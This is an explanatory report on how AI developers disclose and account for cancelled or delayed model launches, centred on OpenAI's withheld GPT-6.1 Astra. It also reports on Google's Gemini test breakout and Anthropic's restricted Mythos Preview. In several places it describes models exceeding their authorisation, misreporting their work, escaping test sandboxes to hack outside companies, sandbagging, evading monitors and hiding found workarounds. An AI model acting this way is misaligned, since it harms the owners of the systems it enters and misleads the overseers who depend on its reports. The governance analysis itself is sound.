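# Public Reporting of Cancelled and Delayed AI Launches: Accountability and Disclosure Rules

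## What counts as a cancelled or delayed launch, and what accountability requires

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each one before offering it to users. Some tests measure how useful the model is, and others check whether it could break into computer networks, do things nobody authorised, or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The results, called pre-deployment findings, inform the release decision, which is the developer's choice to launch, delay, restrict or cancel the model. A release decision is safety-driven when its stated or documented reason is a risk that the developer found in the model or feared from it.

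The developer runs most of these tests itself and decides whether to launch, largely in private. A launch makes some of this public, because the company then has a product to describe. When a launch is cancelled or delayed, outsiders usually find out only if the company announces it, a journalist reports it, or it appears in a legal filing. Whether that is enough depends on exactly what the company decided and what it owes to whom afterwards.

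### Five decisions

News reports speak of "cancelled" and "delayed" models, but those words cover at least five different decisions.

| Decision | What the company does | What an outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a release | Drops the plan to offer the model to users | Nothing, unless the plan was already public |
| Postponing a release | Keeps the plan and moves the date | A missed date, if there was a public one, and eventually the launch |
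| Restricting a release | Gives access to selected users only | The selected users, and usually an announcement |
| Delaying internal deployment | Keeps the model from its own staff for a time | Almost nothing |
| Delaying or pausing training | Puts off or stops the computing that produces or improves a model | Almost nothing |

Customers wait for releases and reporters ask about them, so the public may notice a change of plan. A delayed model is also eventually released, normally with a system card (the developer's published report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards), where the company can explain the delay. A cancelled model is never released, so the company has no such occasion to explain its decision. When a company restricts a release, the public knows the model exists but not why the company chose those limits.

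Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, has no outside audience. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Such a model can do damage even if it is never released to customers, and if it fails the review before internal deployment, no public date slips.

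Training pauses are even harder for outsiders to see. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). IT之家 reported that the company stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days the following month, after a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to reach the internet on 20 September. Outsiders could not have inferred either pause from the company's product releases, because it launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that September, the releases listed in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

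The five are not always easy to tell apart. A postponement without a new date may turn out to be a cancellation. A developer can also retrain a cancelled model and release it under the next version number, in which case little besides the name was cancelled.

### From test result to decision

Developers use safety frameworks to set out in advance, at least in outline, how they will respond to a dangerous finding. These published policies describe which test results call for which safeguards or for a halt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, by GovAI's count in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the elements these frameworks share, a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

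OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit procedure. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards that level requires.

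Next, staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker might get round the refusals, and compare the scores with levels set beforehand. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.

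If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. These options do not include cancelling the launch, and the group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

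OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic works in a similar way. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic presents as an independent check on the company, of their decision. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models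 add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

At both companies, the person who runs the business also makes the final decisions on safety, either alone or with one other executive. Other people at the companies can object, and some can overrule those decisions, but none of them has to tell the public when they do.

### What the companies promise to publish when a model fails

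OpenAI makes no specific promise to disclose cancelled or delayed launches. Its Preparedness Framework commits it to publishing test results, and its reasoning, for "major deployments". The accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, refers to findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to publish its assessments "when a model launches". OpenAI therefore need not publish its assessment of a model that fails. If it ever lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them, it promises to acknowledge the change publicly, but it makes no matching promise about a model it holds back.

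A company can volunteer the information, and OpenAI has. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

Anthropic ties publication to a regular schedule and to internal use as well as to launches, which covers more cases than launches alone. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on every publicly deployed model, plus any internally deployed model whose risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has such a model in internal use, even if it never sells access to the model.

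Suppose Anthropic finishes a model but cancels its release because of the test results. The public should eventually learn about the model if Anthropic's researchers keep using it for large-scale autonomous work, but no clause requires disclosure if they stop using it. For a model kept in-house, the disclosure duty covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and automated AI research, but not help with chemical or biological weapons. A Risk Report must review certain decisions to deploy models internally, but it does not have to cover decisions to withhold one.

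The companies can also rewrite these promises. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing its framework in August 2026, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July of that year. Revision is sensible when the technology moves this fast, but it makes it hard to hold a company to what it once wrote. For example, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (May 2025) reported that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before releasing a model that needed the third, then released one without having met the original commitment in full. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that it changes the policy through a defined process with board approval. That may be true, but Anthropic designed the process itself.

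### Why motives are hard to read

A company that says it delayed a launch for safety reasons may be telling the truth but omitting most of the explanation. Weak performance, computing costs, legal exposure and safety concerns can all delay the same model, and these causes often overlap.

Performance and safety reasons for cancelling a launch can overlap. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at persisting with hard tasks, but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. An agent that misreports its own work is a safety problem, but it is also a bad product, and a company might well shelve it for that reason alone.

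Cost is just as hard to separate from safety as a reason for delay. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a developer postpones a launch because it lacks the computers to run both the model and the monitor, an executive could honestly call it a safety delay or a budget delay. A company whose agents have recently broken into someone else's systems also faces more legal risk from another incident, which pushes it towards the same decision as concern for the public would.

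A company may still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement to CNBC, relayed by Israel National News, that the company wants its models to be safe internally too but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore be approved for employees even if it is not safe enough for customers, and an announcement that its release was cancelled does not establish whether it was approved for internal use.

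### What accountability requires

A company that holds back a risky product still has more to account for. Outside scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the Astra decision, and one of them, Andrea Baronchelli, compared it to a carmaker keeping back a car with unreliable brakes. Unlike that car, though, a withheld model may be in use inside the company. Its flaw may also affect models already on sale. And a reputation for caution is worth money to an AI company, whether or not it has earned it, so its account of its own caution needs the same scrutiny as any other commercial claim.

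The standard definition of accountability in political science comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens complains that people use the word for almost anything good about an institution, and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor, or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

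The two most important parts of this definition are the obligation to give an account and the possibility of consequences. An actor that is free to give any account it likes, or none, is not accountable in Bovens's sense, however informative the account. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information", even if nobody is penalised. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

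Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the scheme fits a private developer reasonably well. OpenAI's chief executive is accountable to a board that can ask for reports and reverse decisions, even though this happens in private. A blog post about a dangerous finding is not accountability, because it addresses the general public and no particular reader has the standing to reply. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability.

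In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), development scholar Jonathan Fox distinguishes clear transparency from opaque transparency. Clear transparency gives reliable information about how an institution behaves and who is responsible, while opaque transparency releases material that does not show how the institution actually makes decisions or with what results. Fox also distinguishes soft accountability, in which institutions have to answer for their conduct, from hard accountability, in which sanctions or remedies are also available. Opaque disclosure need not lead even to soft accountability, and clear disclosure need not lead to hard accountability. Publicity works largely through shame, which some institutions can tolerate.

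Bovens and Fox disagree about whether answering without any prospect of sanctions deserves the name of accountability. Little hangs on the label if one keeps the components apart, and four questions do that for any channel through which a release decision might come out, and for any law that might force it out:

1. Does the decision become known? This is bare transparency: someone outside the company learns that it cancelled, postponed or restricted a model, or held up its training or internal use.
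2. Does the company explain it? An explanation gives the finding, the standard the model missed and who decided. "Safety concerns" on its own is closer to Fox's opaque kind.
3. Can an outsider check the explanation? Bovens's forum must be able to question and judge, and for that it needs access to test results, documents or the model itself.
4. Does anything follow from it? A regulator might act, a customer might leave, or the company might have to change its practice.

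The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. Anthropic's policy requires it, in some circumstances, to give outside reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report and let them publish their disagreements. This allows a real check, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. Conversely, investors can sell their shares because of a news story that nobody outside the company has been able to verify.

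## Press reports and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release at 6 p.m. New York time on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) said that OpenAI had been days or weeks away from launching the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, but had dropped the plan after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision that evening. By 9:45 p.m., the Associated Press had published a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

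The Journal's story came at an awkward time for OpenAI to keep quiet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak at its annual developer conference the next day, and its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting on AI. A Senate subcommittee had a hearing on rogue AI agents later in the week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day the Journal's story appeared. OpenAI has often used the conference to show new products, so developers might have asked about the next Astra even without the story.

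### Leak or interview?

It matters how the Journal got the story. If an employee leaked it, the press can find out about a cancelled model without the company's consent. But if OpenAI offered it, the company chose to disclose the cancellation, and a company that didn't want to could have kept it secret.

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI cooperated with the newspaper. Zeff attributes the test results to an interview with Jain, and a head of safety systems does not normally discuss a cancelled product with a newspaper without the company's agreement. OpenAI had a statement ready for other outlets within hours. It had also worked with a single outlet before. In August, Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) as an exclusive on the same day that OpenAI published its own post about the dangers of the first Astra model.

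The interview certainly took place, but a leak may have prompted it. Reporters who hear a rumour usually take it to the company, and a company that expects a story anyway has good reason to offer an official who can explain it. Beaumont credits the Journal with being first but does not say who contacted whom. It is perhaps slightly more likely that the interview was arranged without an earlier leak.

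### What OpenAI disclosed

Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Both faults may be side effects of the model's main improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. An agent that gives up less often will more often reach a point where it can continue only by doing something nobody approved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain calling this a trade-off.

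Descriptions of the model's dishonesty differ in severity. Zeff wrote of "higher levels of deception", which sounds like a model that lies to its users. In the sentence that most outlets quoted, Jain said that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user", which sounds more like careless reporting on its work. Both could be fair descriptions of the same test results, and readers would need to see those results to judge which is closer.

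News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. In their headlines, Beaumont reported that the company was delaying the model, Mint that it was pausing the release, and Engadget that it was cancelling it (*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). Engadget also reported that OpenAI would keep the base model, which is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, and build later versions of GPT-6 on it. This explains the confusion, because OpenAI cancelled one version but kept most of what had gone into making it.

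### What OpenAI kept back

In the remarks quoted in news reports, Jain did not name a test, give a score or pass mark, or say who had made the decision. The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but the public does not know whether Altman made this one or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

It is also unclear which standard the model missed. Misreporting work and exceeding authority are failures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. They are not among the three capabilities for which the framework sets thresholds, so "the bar" that Jain mentioned may be one that OpenAI has never published.

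The description "worse than GPT-6 Astra" is also less informative than it seems, because the evidence on GPT-6 Astra itself is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on. If the institute's result is the better guide, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than a model that already had a problem.

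The GPT-6 Astra card gives an idea of how much OpenAI normally publishes about a model of this kind:

| | GPT-6 Astra, released in September | GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests | A suite of evaluations, plus a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, with no figures |
| Known weaknesses | Several, including that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors | The two areas, in a sentence or so each |
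| Internal use | Tests it had to pass first, a restricted trial period, constant monitoring | A general assurance that OpenAI wants its models safe internally too |
| Corrections | A dated change log, with revised scores | None |

According to the card, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations for Astra models, which a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Astra should have faced those evaluations. OpenAI has not said whether it passed them, or whether employees kept using the model after the company decided not to release it to customers.

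The scientists whom the Science Media Centre asked for comment the next day had no more information than anyone else. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to establish how OpenAI had reached it. Asked what "scope and authorisation" meant, Barez said that OpenAI had not publicly defined the terms and offered a guess. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought government-led regulation would do more good than further talk from companies about slowing down.

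Of the experts, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, commented most directly on the finding. Agents increasingly work in groups, and Baronchelli's research indicates that tests on a single agent cannot always predict how a group will behave, so a small disregard for boundaries could grow as agents interact. But Baronchelli said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The experts could judge only the easy question of whether it is right to withhold a model that fails its tests, not the test results themselves.

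### What happened next

Jain said OpenAI would investigate the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, Engadget reports. A warning from Barez applies to this plan: training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem, and one would need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere.

Four weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI published the first relevant document, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the sibling model GPT-6.1 Terra. The report's alignment chapter has sections on whether the model respects warnings and whether it avoids deceiving users. OpenAI therefore either already had named tests for at least one of the faults it had described in September or developed them soon afterwards. It could presumably have published GPT-6.1 Astra's results in the same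 format.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) still relied on Jain's sentence from September to explain why the previous version had never appeared. OpenAI's launch material skips over the missing model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol, the company's cheaper model, with GPT-6.1 Sol, but compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra.

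OpenAI's safety report for the new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), seems to follow the same pattern. Its headings on training, internal deployment and dangerous capabilities do not name GPT-6.1 Astra. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and in those findings OpenAI again compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So OpenAI withheld one model in September partly because it misreported its work, and seven weeks later released another that is also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have withheld it mainly for its overreach. The similar scores on agentic work suggest that OpenAI had dealt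 with the overreach. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI repaired both faults or decided to tolerate one of them.

The similar scores are a little less reassuring than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it would in real use. According to thezvi, similar scores under those conditions mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

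On 18 November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra in its post on managing frontier risk as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". The post describes stronger requirements, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use). It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements and that a board committee may oversee them. It does not connect any of this to what happened in September. OpenAI appears not to have published the result of the root-cause investigation. Its main outlet for safety findings, the *Deployment safety* page, has no obvious place for that result because the page's stated purpose is to show how "deployed models" perform.

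### Google and the question it had to answer

Ten days before the Astra story, the Journal had prompted Google to disclose an incident that it had seen no need to publish. Although this did not involve a release decision, it shows what a reporter can obtain by asking.

In May 2026 Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which Google's Gemini had to retrieve data from a fictional company. The company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that in one run the model guessed passwords until it got into the real company's network. It also reports that in two other runs the model searched the web for the name, found login details in public repositories, and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

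Irregular told Google about the hacks in late July. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but did not tell the public until the Journal enquired about seven weeks later. Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It reasoned that the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

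Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look, and nobody had invited Gemini. Other developers caught up in Irregular's tests made a different choice. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and then announced on its own website on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations.

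Google confirmed the event in response to the Journal's enquiry but declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini. Customers therefore cannot tell whether they use the model that guessed those passwords.

### What reporters depend on

By September, Meta had already blamed its own incident on a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing, so a reporter hardly needed a leak to think of asking Google next. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in The Business Times, reports that Irregular independently confirmed parts of the story once it was out. The three companies and the authorities also knew about it.

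Break-ins by AI models tend to have outside witnesses. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. KTVU also reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, published evidence of attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website and noted that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. A cancelled launch leaves no traces on other organizations' servers, so only people who work for the developer know about it unless the developer has brought in outside testers.

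That makes employees the main independent source, and they risk a lot by talking to the press. Technology companies routinely bind staff to confidentiality, and unreleased test results are among the most confidential information they have. Whistleblower laws offer limited help because they mostly protect people who report to the authorities or to their own managers, rather than to a newspaper.

Employees speak more freely about models that are already on sale. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the AI publication Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI had already published a long card that discussed this risk, so Williams was adding an opinion to a public debate. The same remark about GPT-6.1 Astra before 28 September would have revealed that the model existed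 and that something was wrong with it. Some employees leave instead. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, though it does not establish that the resignation caused the disclosure.

Government officials are another possible source. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the first Astra model. But officials can pass on only what a company has told them, and OpenAI did not have to tell them about the delay.

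Most of the time, reporters need the company to cooperate. Interviewing the head of safety is proper and gives readers accurate information from someone who knows, but it leaves the company in control of the date, the spokesperson and the level of detail. Zeff's readers learned about two regressions because Jain was willing to discuss them. If there had been a third, nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask about it.

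The same conditions determine which cases become news. GPT-6.1 Astra had a name, a planned release date and a place in one of the world's best-known consumer products, and its faults fitted with other stories that summer about uncontrolled AI agents. Outlets on several continents covered the story within a day. A dozen developers have published safety frameworks, but the incidents and delays in KTVU's timeline all involve OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. A smaller developer could cancel a model for equally good reasons and receive no press coverage.

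A model involved in a well-known incident can also receive little press attention. According to Fortune (2026), a second unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has never publicly named that model and has since deactivated it. Based on the known facts, it did more harm than GPT-6.1 Astra, yet Fortune gave it only two sentences, in brackets. A model with no public name or launch date is difficult to investigate.

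This should make readers careful with claims about how often such things happen. Zeff called the cancellation a "rare case", and Axios wrote that OpenAI's slowdown in August could be the first of its kind. Both are probably right about the known cases, but neither can know how many models other developers have quietly dropped, and that number can't be inferred from the number of news stories.

### The four questions

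The public learned that the release of GPT-6.1 Astra had been cancelled before its planned launch date. This was partly because of the model's name. Sol and Terra both had a 6.1, so an Astra line that skipped from 6 to 6.2 would have made attentive customers curious.

OpenAI partly explained the cancellation. It named two faults and compared the model with the previous one, which is much better than citing only "safety concerns". But it did not say what standard the model missed or who made the decision, and an explanation should include both under the test set out earlier.

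No outsider could check Jain's statements about GPT-6.1 Astra. The Journal could confirm only that Jain made them, and the other outlets could confirm only that OpenAI stood by them. Google's account of Gemini gave few details, but an outside firm could at least confirm some of the facts.

The disclosure had few traceable consequences. Florida's attorney general was already asking a court to restrain OpenAI, in a lawsuit filed in June. When the company called for a slowdown, the attorney general invited Altman to support that request. OpenAI tightened its internal requirements that autumn, but in its November post it attributed those changes to the Hugging Face attack in July. Customers waited seven weeks for a new Astra. On the day it was released, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

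## Company statements and safety documents

Developers describe a model's safety mainly in its system card, which they write for the launch. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with a short document explaining the model's purpose and how well it worked for different groups of people.

Safety documents have grown longer. The card OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 covers training data, harmful requests, attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards, health advice and factual errors. Its alignment chapter covers deception and disregard for restrictions, and another chapter covers how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, contributed their own evaluations.

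Companies normally publish a system card on or near launch day, so a model that never launches normally gets none, and its test results stay inside the company. The public record therefore describes mostly the models that passed. System cards show how released models did on their developers' tests, but not how often those tests stop a release or how bad a result has to be to stop one.

Companies sometimes write about models that are not for sale. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI revealed that it had paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI told the public about the pause only after it had built new tests, added monitoring, and restored limited access.

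Company statements about cancelled or delayed AI launches have no common format. One way to judge them is to compare what a company said when it held a model back with what it reported when it went ahead with a launch.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but did not release the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a research paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version, but not the training data.

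OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly in six months, but did not say what would make a full release acceptable. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited outside research, including a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version.

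Many AI researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, perhaps for publicity. The model was small enough for outsiders to copy, so they could check the claim themselves. Two graduate students at Brown University trained their own version and released it in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. Today, hardly anyone outside a few large companies could afford to check a claim about a leading model this way.

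### The open-weight model, 2025

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI publicly delayed an open-weight model twice, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of the American technology site's report. Anyone would be able to download the model and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI could not take it back once it was released. In June, Sam Altman postponed the launch by about a month and said only that the company had achieved something unexpected and rather surprising. In July, the week before the model was due, he postponed it indefinitely to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas.

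The July explanation was brief but made sense. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Other motives are possible. Aidan Clark, who led the open-model team, wrote that OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect, which could cover ordinary polishing as well as safety. Earlier the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot had released an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI probably didn't change its plans within hours in response, but Moonshot's release may have made the timing more awkward.

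Altman did not specify which extra tests he wanted or what result would count as a pass. OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. In the accompanying documents, it reported that staff had deliberately retrained the larger one for biological and cyber misuse, and that even this version did not reach the company's High threshold. These were presumably among the tests Altman had wanted, since they address what a stranger could do with a downloaded copy, so OpenAI had met its condition by its own account.

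OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new flaws in the models. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) commended the contest but asked who decides what counts as evidence and how the findings affect the company's decisions. The contest's findings could not have affected the decision to release the models, because contestants needed the published weights to take part.

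### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it declined to offer the model to the general public but published a full system card for it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the card's length as 244 pages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was the first time the company had published a card for a model without making it generally available.

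People may have heard of the model before Anthropic intended. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, dates an accidental leak to 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. The post is weak evidence. A leak could have affected the date of the announcement, but it would not explain the card, because twelve days is too short to run and write up that many tests.

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its skill at hacking. In tests, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give defenders access first so that they could repair software before attackers could use the same skill to break in.

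Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Amazon Web Services was one of them, and Build Fast with AI puts the total at about 50. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it writes, and committed $100 million in usage credits. The restricted release was therefore also a business arrangement, and a document explaining that a model is too good at hacking for general sale is good advertising, even if it is sincere.

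According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. So the best-known case of a company holding back a model for safety reasons happened outside that company's safety framework. Anthropic deserves credit for being more cautious than its rules required. However, outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and if Anthropic had released the model, they might have had no broken rule to cite.

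Under the policy itself, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it attached a different degree of confidence to each part of that conclusion:

- It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible.
- It thought the risk from new kinds of such weapons would stay low even after a general release, but was substantially uncertain about this.
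- It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model.

The card also describes how Anthropic used the model before announcing it. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of a model, because early signs of this model's strength had worried it. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff gained access on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic writes that it later found problems in its safety processes, and the card has a section on the review's limitations. Other sections examine cases in which the model hid that it had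 found a way round its permissions or had access to a test's answers. OpenAI published nothing comparable about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, for some of its testing. They looked at hacking, loss of control, weapons and manipulation. Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have interests of their own, contributed a separate assessment. Outside testing is a better check than a company's word alone, though Anthropic chose the testers and wrote the risk assessment that used their results. A published card at least lets readers catch errors like those Anthropic corrected the day after publication, when it fixed its summary of the Eleos findings and removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model.

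Anthropic announced no plan to sell Mythos Preview widely and did not say what would have to change before a general release. It said that its findings would inform future models and the safeguards released with them.

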